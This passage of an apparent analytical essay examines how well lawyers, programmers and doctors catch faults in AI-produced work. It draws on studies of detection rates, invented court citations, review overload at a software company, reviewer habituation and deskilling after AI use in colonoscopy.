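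The order of difficulty depends on the reader. A lawyer who negotiates supply agreements every week may turn to clause 11.1 before anything else, because the two sides usually argue about the exceptions to the limit, and she will see at once that confidentiality is missing. A lawyer who rarely handles such deals, and has no playbook to compare the draft with, will probably miss it. Both of them could easily miss the change in "Delivery". (This ranking is a guess, since nobody has measured it.)

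A human drafter might well have forgotten the exception too. The conflict seems less likely if one person wrote both provisions, because typing "24 months" into the schedule would probably have reminded her of clause 14.1. *LawFlow* (Das, Le and colleagues, 2025) recorded law students drafting company agreements and found that they went back to earlier steps when they learned something new. The AI systems in that study mostly worked straight through and revised little. Newer systems may revise more, but a reviewer can't tell from the finished text whether the drafter went back.

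A lawyer who has used one template for years also learns where it tends to go wrong. AI drafts may give her less chance to learn this because they can vary widely. A law teacher writing for the Legal Writing Institute (2026) gave the same deal terms to three AI models and got three "wildly different" agreements. She also can't rely on the look of a draft to tell whether AI wrote it. In Hemrajani (2025), *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India*, 61% of the law students who read a consumer complaint drafted by an older version of Claude thought a person had written it, the same percentage as for a junior lawyer's version.

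### The missing experiment

Williams points out that existing studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail, but not how easily people can detect the failures. To measure that for contracts, researchers would have to plant similar faults in AI and human drafts and give both to practising lawyers.

Roy Choudhury and colleagues already have thousands of suitable contracts. They had three specialists in language technology read some of them, but only to confirm that the planted faults were real contradictions. The specialists agreed in 98.58% of cases. Judging a fault once someone has pointed it out is much easier than finding it in a 30-page agreement.

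Even a reliable figure for drafting quality can't show whether the contracts people finally sign are better or worse, because that also depends on how many faults reviewers catch. If every unreliable draft in the LegalBenchmarks.ai study counts as faulty, the best AI tool would produce about 27 faulty drafts in 100 and the lawyers about 43. If reviewers catch 70% of the faulty drafts from both sources, about 8 AI drafts and 13 human drafts get through, and the tool is clearly safer. But if faults in AI drafts are harder to see and reviewers catch only half of them, about 13 AI drafts get through as well, and the tool has no advantage.

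LegalBenchmarks.ai also surveyed 72 lawyers who use AI for legal work. It found that 55% were comfortable with tools that are less than 90% accurate, while only 6% insisted on 100%. Accepting some errors is reasonable if the lawyers' own review catches most of them, but they seem to find that review burdensome. When asked what would most increase their use of AI, 35% chose easier verification and only 21% chose better accuracy.

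An AI tool's stated confidence is a poor guide to which answers a lawyer should check. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested three AI systems on 60 problems in Indian contract law. Meta AI gave confident wrong answers to 31.7% of them (19 problems), Perplexity to 15% and ChatGPT to 6.7%. Meta AI often applied rules that Parliament had since amended, and its average stated confidence was 9.1 out of 10. A lawyer who checked only the answers given with low confidence would have missed most of these errors.

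### What law students caught in debt cases

The closest thing to a detection rate for lawyers comes from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). When someone is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, a court can rule for the creditor without a trial, but its staff should first check that the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements. The researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training in this check, then had them review real case files from Los Angeles. The files averaged about 55 pages, and the students had up to ten minutes for each.

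The researchers randomly assigned students to work alone or with an AI assistant, which gave a recommendation on each requirement and quoted the supporting passages. Three trained research assistants independently examined every file to establish the right answers. The table covers the five requirements on which the files had defects, with 204 file reviews in each group.

| Requirement | Defects | Caught without AI | Caught with AI |
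|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment proved and within the time limit | 32 | 91% | 97% |
| Debtor's address proved | 19 | 68% | 63% |
| Sum requested matches the original claim | 18 | 61% | 94% |
| Balance owed proved | 14 | 79% | 86% |
| Every sale of the debt proved | 6 | 50% | 50% |

Together, these come to about 67 of 89 defects (75%) without AI and 75 of 89 (84%) with it. Worledge and colleagues warn that the numbers are small and that several differences depend on one or two cases. Students who worked alone also raised many false alarms. On all five requirements, more than half of their rejections were wrong.

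Even so, 75% is much higher than the programmers' rate for silent defects. The students had an explicit list of requirements, and most of the checks involved finding a fact in the papers and comparing it with another. A lawyer who checks a supply agreement against a playbook has a similar task. Lawyers probably catch a smaller share of the risks that the playbook doesn't cover.

A written list doesn't guarantee good checking either. In the invoice study, Whitehouse and colleagues had lawyers and billing staff check 50 legal bills against written billing rules. The best human group scored 43% on a measure that penalises both missed violations and false alarms, while the best AI models scored 81%. Onit sells software for this kind of work, so it had an interest in the result.

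Reviewers can also perform far better in a study than at work. In the Los Angeles court, the attorneys who do these checks have about four minutes per case. Worledge and colleagues examined a random sample of 92 requests and found six with defects that should have prevented any judgment. The court had rejected none of the six on those grounds. The students who worked alone, with more time and a checklist, correctly rejected about 8 of 11 such files. Six cases are very few, and the court may read some requirements more leniently than the researchers did, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

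### Invented citations in court filings

The best public record of failed review in ordinary practice concerns court filings. AI systems sometimes invent cases, and lawyers sometimes cite them to a judge. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database of such incidents, and Williams puts its total at over 2,293 in mid-2026. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports a separate search that found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, with the number growing every year.

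One recent example is *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, which a federal court in Mississippi decided in June 2026. A lawyer filed documents with hallucinations even though the law firm's written policy required its lawyers to verify AI output independently. The court ordered the lawyer to take training courses on AI tools. Williams criticises the policy for not specifying how much verification the tool and the task required. This seems generous to the lawyer, because although it is hard to decide how much to verify a legal argument, anybody can look up whether a case exists.

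The faults in the supply agreement are much harder to catch, since no database lists the exceptions that a particular liability clause should have. In court, the opposing lawyer also has a strong reason to expose a false citation, and the judge may check it too, usually within weeks or months, but the motor supplier's lawyer has no such reason to point out the missing exception.

The filings mostly show that some lawyers didn't check at all, even by opening the cited cases, so they provide little evidence of how many faults, easy or hard, a careful lawyer would find in a contract. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that lawyers in the early cases repeatedly said they hadn't known an AI system could make things up, or that they had treated it like an ordinary legal database.

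The database also can't give a rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers have prepared with AI. If there were 100,000 of them, 2,293 incidents would be 2.3%. If there were ten million, it would be 0.02%. The increase over time is just as hard to interpret. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share that detection software flagged as containing AI text rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. With that much more AI text in circulation, the number of incidents could rise steeply even while lawyers were checking more carefully. (Not all the filers are lawyers, either, since people who represent themselves also use AI.)

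Calculating a detection rate would also require the number of invented citations that lawyers caught before filing, which is missing. The recorded incidents probably include too few of the subtler errors. One public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described asking an AI research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. The defender said the tool gives the kind of answer that sounds reasonable and cites a real case but misstates what the case says. A judge who only checks that the case exists won't notice the error.

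### Costly gaps in contracts that people wrote

Lawyers also missed expensive faults long before AI drafted contracts. Roy Choudhury and colleagues cite *Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*, an American dispute over a contract that lacked a waiver of consequential damages, which are losses that follow indirectly from a breach, such as lost profits. A single sentence could have excluded them. Without it, the contractor was liable for $14.5 million, more than twenty times its fee.

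Neither this famous case nor the database of court filings gives a rate, but the case shows that the human baseline includes omissions as serious as the one in clause 11.1. Such faults are also hard to count, because the missing waiver was a disaster for the contractor but lucky for the casino. An experiment with planted omissions would therefore have to tell reviewers which party they represent, so that they could judge whether a missing sentence is a fault.

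## What happens to human review when there are many more drafts?

In the experiments with programmers and law students, the researchers decided how many drafts each person saw. At work there is no such limit, and an AI system can finish another draft while a reviewer is still reading the last one. The reviewer can work longer hours, let drafts wait, read each one less carefully, or approve some without reading them. The best evidence on which of these happens comes from software, where the hosting system records every pull request, comment and approval.

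### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks the attempt using company records that cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The unnamed company sells customer-support software and put no limit on its developers' use of AI tools.

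The company reached the target after ten months. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of all pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. It is less certain how much of the increase AI caused, because developers chose when to start using it. He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output about one and a half times.

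The total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, since more people were also submitting code, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review. The pull requests were also longer, with the median rising from 35 changed lines to 61.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a substantive review, meaning that a person wrote a comment, fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

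These percentages hide the fact that people were doing more reviewing than before. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 the company had about 310 in April 2026, and He and colleagues' shares translate roughly into these numbers:

| What people did with the pull request | Early 2025 (of 100) | April 2026 (of 310) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it silently | 50 | 146 |
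| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. Late in the period, the company began to accept some changes with an AI review and an automatic approval.

A reviewer can read forty lines closely and approve them without commenting because she found no problems. Half of the company's pull requests already got silent approvals before the target existed. But the median reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month while her silent approvals roughly doubled, so either the new code had fewer problems per pull request or she was finding a smaller share of them.

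The decline in human review is probably due more to the volume of work and the company's decision to let AI reviewers handle more of it than to greater trust in AI-written code, which reviewers don't seem to have checked any less. A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. Those with the AI label drew about 9% more human comments and were just as likely to get a human review.

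### Safer drafts, more faults

Recall the reviewer who lets four faulty drafts through out of 100, because 10% are faulty and she catches 60% of those. Now suppose that a better AI system halves the share of faulty drafts to 5% but triples the number of drafts, and that her detection rate drops to 40% because she has less time for each. The number of escaped errors is then

$$300 \times 0.05 \times (1 - 0.40) = 9.$$

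The risk that any one draft is faulty and passes her review has fallen from 4% to 3%. But nine faulty drafts are now in use instead of four, and if they are equally serious, the total harm has more than doubled. To keep the number in use at four, she would have to catch 11 of the 15 faulty drafts, or 73%.

Her detection rate can fall to 40% even if she reads as carefully as before. If she reads 200 of the 300 drafts and approves the other 100 unread, she catches 60% of the faulty drafts in the first group and none in the second, or 40% overall. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of drafts with any human review ended at 68%, although the AI reviewers presumably caught some of the faults in the rest.

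Someone deciding whether to let AI draft a particular contract should look at the 3% risk per draft. The new arrangement is also safer for the same amount of work, provided that 300 drafts really amount to three times as much work as 100. But a customer who keeps her data in the company's software is exposed to all nine faults, however many useful features came with them.

He and colleagues could not measure how much useful work the extra pull requests did. But the pull requests also grew larger, which is evidence that the increase did not come from splitting the same work into smaller pieces. With 3.1 times as many pull requests, the company's total number of escaped errors stays level only if the risk per pull request falls by about two-thirds.

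### What reverts can reveal

When a merged change turns out to be bad, programmers can undo it with another pull request, called a revert. If thinner review had suddenly let much worse code through, some of it would have crashed or broken something within days, and reverts would have jumped. He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly.

The researchers also checked for quick repairs. Within a week of merging an AI-written pull request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other pull requests. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new-feature request, which suggests they were simply busier. Together with the reverts, this is fair evidence against a sudden fall in quality.

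It is much weaker evidence about silent defects, because nobody reverts a change until somebody notices a problem. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 merged changes used to have a visible fault and 10 a silent one, and that the numbers are now 20 and 30. The share of faulty changes has risen from 3% to 5%, and the revert rate is still 2%. (These numbers are invented.)

He and colleagues also caution that developers may choose safer tasks for AI, and that counting reverts and quick fixes misses code that works but becomes hard to maintain. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times, but pull requests rose faster, so the share that were reverted stayed low. Bug fixes rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests in the same analysis. The researchers had no access to the company's list of reported bugs, so they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones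 that AI had introduced.

### Why a few more drafts can mean a much longer wait

Delay is the cost of overload that everybody notices, and it doesn't grow in proportion to the work. Suppose one reviewer can handle ten drafts in an eight-hour day, at an average of 48 minutes each. Drafts arrive at random moments and some take longer than others. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average time from a draft's arrival to the end of its review, in working days, is

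$$T = \frac{1}{c - a},$$

where *c* is the number of drafts she can review in a day and *a* is the number that arrive. With *c* at 10, this gives:

| Drafts arriving per day | Share of her capacity in use | Average time until she has finished a draft |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 1.6 working hours |
| 8 | 80% | 4 working hours |
| 9 | 90% | 8 working hours |
| 9.5 | 95% | 16 working hours |
| 9.9 | 99% | 80 working hours |

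If a reviewer can check ten drafts a day, going from five drafts a day to eight adds less than two and a half hours to the average wait, but going from 9 to 9.9 adds nine working days. Waits grow this way because drafts arrive irregularly. If four come in together, a reviewer with some spare time clears them by the afternoon, while one with almost none carries them over to the next day, when more arrive. She can't use a quiet hour on Tuesday to review drafts that arrive on Thursday. At ten drafts a day or more she never catches up, so a reviewer who was already using half her capacity can't handle twice as many drafts without changing something.

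Real teams are more flexible than this model. Several reviewers can share a queue, urgent drafts can go first, and authors may slow down when nobody answers. In more realistic models, delay still climbs steeply near full capacity, but the climb starts at a somewhat higher workload.

Reading less carefully is tempting because, by the same formula, it greatly shortens the delay. If 9.5 drafts arrive a day and the reviewer cuts her average review from 48 minutes to 40, she can handle twelve a day, and the average turnaround drops from 16 hours to 3.2. Letting one draft in five skip review has nearly the same effect. Her colleagues notice the faster answers at once, but neither she nor they will notice the faults she would have found in the missing eight minutes.

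The delays in He and colleagues' company fit this picture. At the 2025 peak, the slowest tenth of pull requests took more than about 66 hours from first commit (the first saved piece of work) to completion, but the figure then fell. Among pull requests with a substantive human review, the same measure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, slower than the 63 hours before the increase. The overall figure recovered because more changes bypassed this kind of review.

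### What the reviewers say

Records of clicks and comments can't show what a reviewer was thinking. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them chosen for their heavy review load. The researchers, three of whom work at Microsoft out of a team of four, then surveyed a random sample of the company's code review participants in July and August 2026 and received 2,590 usable responses.

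Some questions asked people who had worked as developers before AI-assisted coding what had changed since. The table leaves out those who saw no change either way:

| Reported change | Agreed | Said the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| My review has shifted towards design and intent | 71% | 14% |
| Reviewing feels less like mentoring | 62% | 19% |
| Pull requests are too large more often | 60% | 13% |
| Keeping up with reviews is harder | 56% | 22% |
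| Review is more mentally draining | 56% | 24% |
| Authors are unable to explain a change more often | 49% | 26% |
| I review less thoroughly than I wanted more often | 47% | 19% |
| I feel pressure to review faster more often | 42% | 13% |
| Code is subtly incorrect more often | 40% | 26% |

About 35% said that at least half the time their reviews were less thorough than they wanted, and 27% said they encountered subtly incorrect code that often. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken the way people read their email almost all the time. The team realised this only after merging the fix. Another interviewee, discussing time pressure, said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

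These figures need some caution. Newman and colleagues emailed 28,130 people, of whom 9% responded and 6% finished. People fed up with reviewing may have been keener to answer, or the most overloaded may have had no time to, so it's hard to say which way the sample is biased. Most of the questions about change went to only 240 to 320 people. All the answers are also self-reports, and although reviewers can report that they rushed, they can't report faults they didn't notice.

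Forty-seven percent of respondents said that descriptions lacked necessary context less often than before, while 20% said this happened more often. On average, authors also ignored reviewers' comments slightly less than before. But the interviewees, who were senior and had more to review, complained that authors ignored comments more often, so this problem may have worsened for the people who do most of the reviewing.

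The shift towards design and intent could be useful. Tests can't show whether a change solves the right problem, and 56% of respondents said they now spent more effort on checking this. Several interviewees said that AI tools removed small errors and freed them for this work, but others focused on the high level because they had no time for the rest. A reviewer who reads only for design will miss a single wrong symbol unless a test or an AI reviewer catches it first. Respondents also tended to say that authors discussed designs with them less in advance, so reviewers may first see a design after someone has built it.

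Engineers may learn to review code partly from the comments they get on their own, so the loss of mentoring matters for later reviewers. Half of the respondents found review less useful for learning new ways of coding, and 28% disagreed. One interviewee no longer felt like a mentor because the junior engineer just passed the comments on to an AI system. Respondents were more evenly divided on whether review had become less useful for keeping up an understanding of the codebase, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing.

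### AI help has not made the load feel lighter

In Newman and colleagues' survey, 82% of respondents had used AI in their own reviewing. Among those asked about its effects, 78% said it improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it made them faster. But respondents who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the review load than those who didn't. Newman and colleagues also tested how often people used AI for review, and whether and how often they saw its comments on pull requests. None of these measures was linked to less difficulty in keeping up.

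The most likely explanation is that overloaded people turn to AI, and one interviewee built a review agent for that reason. Reviewers can also be right that each review takes less time and still fall behind, if the number of reviews grows enough to outweigh the time saved on each. The result does rule out relief large enough to show up in a simple comparison of AI users with non-users.

*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) comes closer to measuring cause and effect. It studied open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer changes to, and followed 689 maintainers, the people who decide what goes into such projects, before and after they began using GitHub's Copilot Reviewer. Compared with maintainers who had not adopted the tool, those who adopted it reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments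 on each. Pull requests from people jumped in the first month and then fell below the comparison group's level, while those from automated accounts kept rising.

Contributors may have sent more pull requests because they expected a quick first response. But maintainers chose when to adopt the tool, and some may have adopted it because they expected a busy period. Adoption was associated with slightly faster merging of people's pull requests, but slower merging of those from automated accounts.

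When Newman and colleagues asked which other measures helped most, 27% of respondents put self-review by the author before submission among their top two, and 26% chose giving reviewers more context on what the author intended. Both measures shift work from the reviewer to the person who used the AI system. In addition, 57% of respondents had become more selective about which parts of a pull request they looked at. That is sensible if they pick the risky parts, but they have to know which parts those are.

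### Do reviewers get used to approving?

Overload is one reason reviews become less thorough. Habit could be another, because someone who has approved fifty sound drafts from the same agent may stop expecting a bad one. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub during 2025. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. (Most reviews end in comments without a verdict.) The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of people's reviews.

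Yu and colleagues conclude that habituation under a growing workload best explains the rise in approvals of agent-written pull requests. The pull requests hadn't become smaller, and reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general, since approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months. The reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most, whereas reviewers who had merely learned that the agents were good would, they reason, approve more often but inspect just as closely.

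More approvals and fewer comments may not mean that reviewers are paying less attention, because a reviewer who reads every line will also approve more and comment less if the code is better. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality, and they acknowledge that the rise in approvals would be rational if the agents had improved. They found that approvals tracked each reviewer's own experience rather than the date, which counts against a general improvement in the agents. But people also learn which jobs to give an agent, so the code could have improved project by project. The median wait for a review also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which looks more like a backlog than reflexive approval.

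### Review rates in open-source AI projects

Review changed less in a larger set of open-source projects than at the company in He and colleagues' study. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) measured review in 2,135 repositories (separately stored projects) belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. From early 2024 to mid-2026, another person consistently reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI. The share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI.

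That gap disappears when Bodkin and colleagues weight each repository by its number of regular contributors instead of its number of pull requests. In an invented example, a project with 40 contributors receives 100 pull requests from AI and 400 from people, and reviews 80% of each group. Another project, with two contributors, receives 100 from AI and 20 from people, and reviews 60% of each. Across all the pull requests, the review rate is 70% for AI and 79% for people, although neither project treats the two differently. When the projects are weighted by contributors, both rates are 79%. The 8.1-point gap may therefore reflect where AI-written code is common more than how reviewers treat it.

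Human review fell short most clearly for 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, evidently with automation. About 50% of their pull requests had a human review in early 2024, but that share later dropped below 30%. When Bodkin and colleagues limited the comparison to the same active repositories throughout, it dropped to about 40%. These accounts grew from 4.7% of merged pull requests to 15.2%, so overall review coverage would have fallen even if no reviewer had changed her habits. Bodkin and colleagues selected the accounts by volume alone and don't claim that AI wrote their code.

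They also counted human comments per thousand lines in the pull requests that people did review. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 46% of its early-2024 level for code without traces of AI and to 36% for code with them. Reviewers may have been paying less attention, but the amount of code also grew a great deal. If a pull request doubles in length and the reviewer still leaves two comments, her rate per line halves. Some of the code without traces was probably AI-written too, because many tools leave no mark.

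### The missing figures for contracts

All these measurements come from software development. The Thomson Reuters surveys show how many legal professionals use AI, but not how many contracts each lawyer now reviews or how long each review takes. To match He and colleagues' analysis, a legal department would have to publish monthly counts of the drafts it received, the lawyers who reviewed them, the hours they spent and the drafts they approved unchanged. For a law firm that has AI systems draft most of its contracts, the most useful number would be how many each supervising lawyer approves in a day. Without such figures, it is impossible to tell whether each contract now gets less review too.

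Human review might become less thorough for code than for contracts, because the number of deals limits the number of contracts. A maker of food mixers doesn't need three motor suppliers just because its lawyer can draft a supply agreement in an hour. But each deal can go through more drafts if both sides use AI to produce new markups overnight.

Contracts also tend to arrive in bunches, for instance when a sales team tries to close its deals before the end of a quarter. Take a department that can review ten contracts a day and normally gets eight. If 14 a day arrive in the last week of the quarter, it ends that week with 20 waiting and needs two more weeks to clear them. The lawyers will be under pressure to read faster during that last week.

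The closest legal evidence comes from the Los Angeles court in Worledge and colleagues' study, where attorneys have only a few minutes for each debt case and let faulty requests through. That workload was unrelated to AI drafting, but it suggests that legal review can become superficial when there are too many files.

Contracts also lack a close equivalent of the revert rate. A legal department could count amendments and disputes per thousand contracts, but the count would lag years behind the reviews.

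## Do experts lose the ability to check once they stop drafting?

A lawyer who reviews 300 AI drafts a year has little time left to write contracts herself. Most of today's reviewers learned to spot a missing exception or a backwards comparison by drafting, and by finding out from a senior colleague or a failed test what they had got wrong. If that knowledge fades without use, reviewers will catch fewer faults even when they have plenty of time. People entering these professions now may never acquire it.

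### An argument from the control room

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic case for worrying that people lose the ability to check work they no longer do themselves. Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing mainly about industrial plants where computers had taken over the controls and the people who used to run the process now watched it.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Skills deteriorate without use, so an operator who once ran the plant expertly may be a beginner again by the time he has to step in. He will also need more skill than normal operation requires, because something unusual will have gone wrong.

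Knowledge fades in the same way. People remember best what they use often, and Bainbridge argued that operators learn how a plant behaves only by acting on what they know and seeing whether it worked, which a classroom course can't replace. The first operators to supervise an automated plant manage because they used to run it by hand, but she warned that later generations won't have those skills.

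An operator who only watches the computer still needs the knowledge he is losing, because he has to judge whether its decisions are right. He also has to judge a computer that the company installed because it makes better decisions than he does. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators hardly ever get any practice.

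Some of Bainbridge's argument doesn't apply to contracts and code. It relied partly on experiments showing that people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens, but a reviewer can stop and reread the text. She also seldom has to take over within seconds. The point about knowledge and feedback does apply, especially to contracts. A lawyer drafting the payroll contract's liability clause has to ask what data the supplier will hold, but she can review one without asking, and she will seldom learn what she missed.

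In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, concluding that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who delegate work to an agent get less practice at looking for evidence, doubting what they read and solving problems step by step, so they get worse at all three. People also approve so many of the agent's requests that they stop paying attention to them. This is a position paper, and some of its support is indirect, such as developers' accounts of their own boredom and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. The evidence makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show how much checking ability a professional loses, or how fast.

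### Losing a skill and never having had it

Two lawyers reviewing the payroll contract in 2031 might both miss the data-leak exception, but for different reasons. One drafted contracts for fifteen years, stopped in 2026, and has since lost the skill through lack of practice, which is called deskilling. A few weeks of drafting might bring it back. The other qualified in 2026 and has only ever reviewed AI drafts. She never developed the skill, so she needs the training that her colleague got as a junior.

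An employer can easily overlook the second lawyer's problem while the first still works alongside her and catches the errors she misses. Research on one problem also tells us little about the other. An experiment with learners can't show that experts forget, and even if a study finds that experts kept their skills, beginners may still fail to acquire them.

### Fifty-two programmers learn a new library

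Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran the best experiment on learning, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python regularly to work with Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them knew. Trio helps a program do several things at once, such as running a clock while it waits for a file.

After a warm-up without AI, participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. The researchers randomly gave half the participants an AI assistant that could see their code and write the complete answer to either task. They told everyone to finish as fast as possible.

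All the participants then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's main ideas. Shen and Tamkin left out questions about writing code, partly because they expect that skill to matter less as AI tools spread.

The group with AI scored 17% lower, which the researchers equate to two grade points. The gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, so a typical member of the AI group would have scored below roughly three in four of the others. According to a summary by Engineer's Codex, a software blog, the gap was largest on the debugging questions, which most resemble a reviewer's work. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, because some participants spent over 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more because its members ran into errors and had to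 resolve them on their own.

Scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and sorted the AI users into six patterns. In three of them, people asked for explanations, asked only about concepts, or had the assistant write code and then questioned it until they understood the result. Average scores in these patterns ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, people handed over the whole task, relied on the assistant more and more, or kept asking it to fix their errors, and average scores ranged from 24% to 39%. Handing over the whole task took 19.5 minutes on average, only a few minutes less than the 22 to 24 minutes for the three higher-scoring patterns.

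These comparisons are much weaker than the main result. Only about 26 people had the assistant, which leaves four or five per pattern of use, and they chose their own pattern. Those who asked why the code works may have learned more anyway.

The experiment also covered only one session, gave the quiz straight afterwards, and used an assistant much weaker than today's coding agents. It measured how well people learned something new, so it can't show that experienced programmers lose what they already know. But experienced programmers often review code that uses an unfamiliar library, and someone who had let the assistant write all the Trio code would be poorly prepared to check the next piece. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) and *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) likewise conclude that AI tools help people finish programming work without understanding it.

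### How beginners read AI-written code

*I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether beginners could follow AI-written code. Thirty-two students from introductory programming courses read short functions written by Code Llama, an AI model from 2023, along with descriptions of what each function was meant to do. They then predicted what each function would actually return for three inputs. They succeeded on 32.5% of the tasks.

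One function was supposed to reverse each word in a list and then sort the list. A faulty version reversed the words, sorted them, and reversed them back. To notice the error, a student has to follow the list through each line instead of trusting that the code does what the description says. Zi and colleagues name automation bias among the students' difficulties, along with unfamiliar Python syntax.

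Beginners would probably have struggled with a professional's code too, but the researchers didn't test that. The result still counts against the idea that people can review code without first learning to write it. Beginners also did much worse than advanced programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

### What happened to experienced doctors

The strongest field evidence that experts may lose a skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the AI was switched on or off at random, depending on the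 date of the examination.

The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, and compared those from the three months before AI was introduced with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors who did them had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

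But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors were therefore busier and may have been seeing different patients. The researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking.

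The mix of patients matters because the figure is the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, and nobody knows how many adenomas there were to find. If the later patients had fewer, the rate would fall even if the doctors were as good as ever. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier rate without AI. This may mean there was less to find. But the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, and the fall in the rate without AI remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex.

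The fall was also much larger among the five women doctors, whose rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the fourteen men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that chance could easily explain. A group with an unusually high rate in one quarter will often have a lower one in the next even if nothing else changes, and the researchers raise this possibility for the centres that started highest. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination didn't change.

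Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such well-established skills wouldn't change much by themselves in a few months. They say this to rule out a general drift over time, but it is also a reason to doubt that the doctors forgot what an adenoma looks like. The doctors may have paid less attention because they were used to the AI marking things for them, and the researchers suggest that they became less focused and motivated. A habit like that might be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

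### Later studies found no loss

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A Norwegian trial has since pointed the other way. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.)

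The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. Given the uncertainty, a modest decline is possible, but one as steep as the Polish estimate is unlikely. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it. AI helped them while they used it, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was not measurably better than their first. However, three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

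A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, covered three years at one centre. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports that detection without AI didn't decline, and that doctors who were already good at detection improved. The team included developers of the AI system, so an independent replication would be useful. Together, the three studies suggest that some loss of skill is possible, but that expert skill doesn't consistently decline severely within a few months or years of using AI.

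### From colonoscopy to contracts

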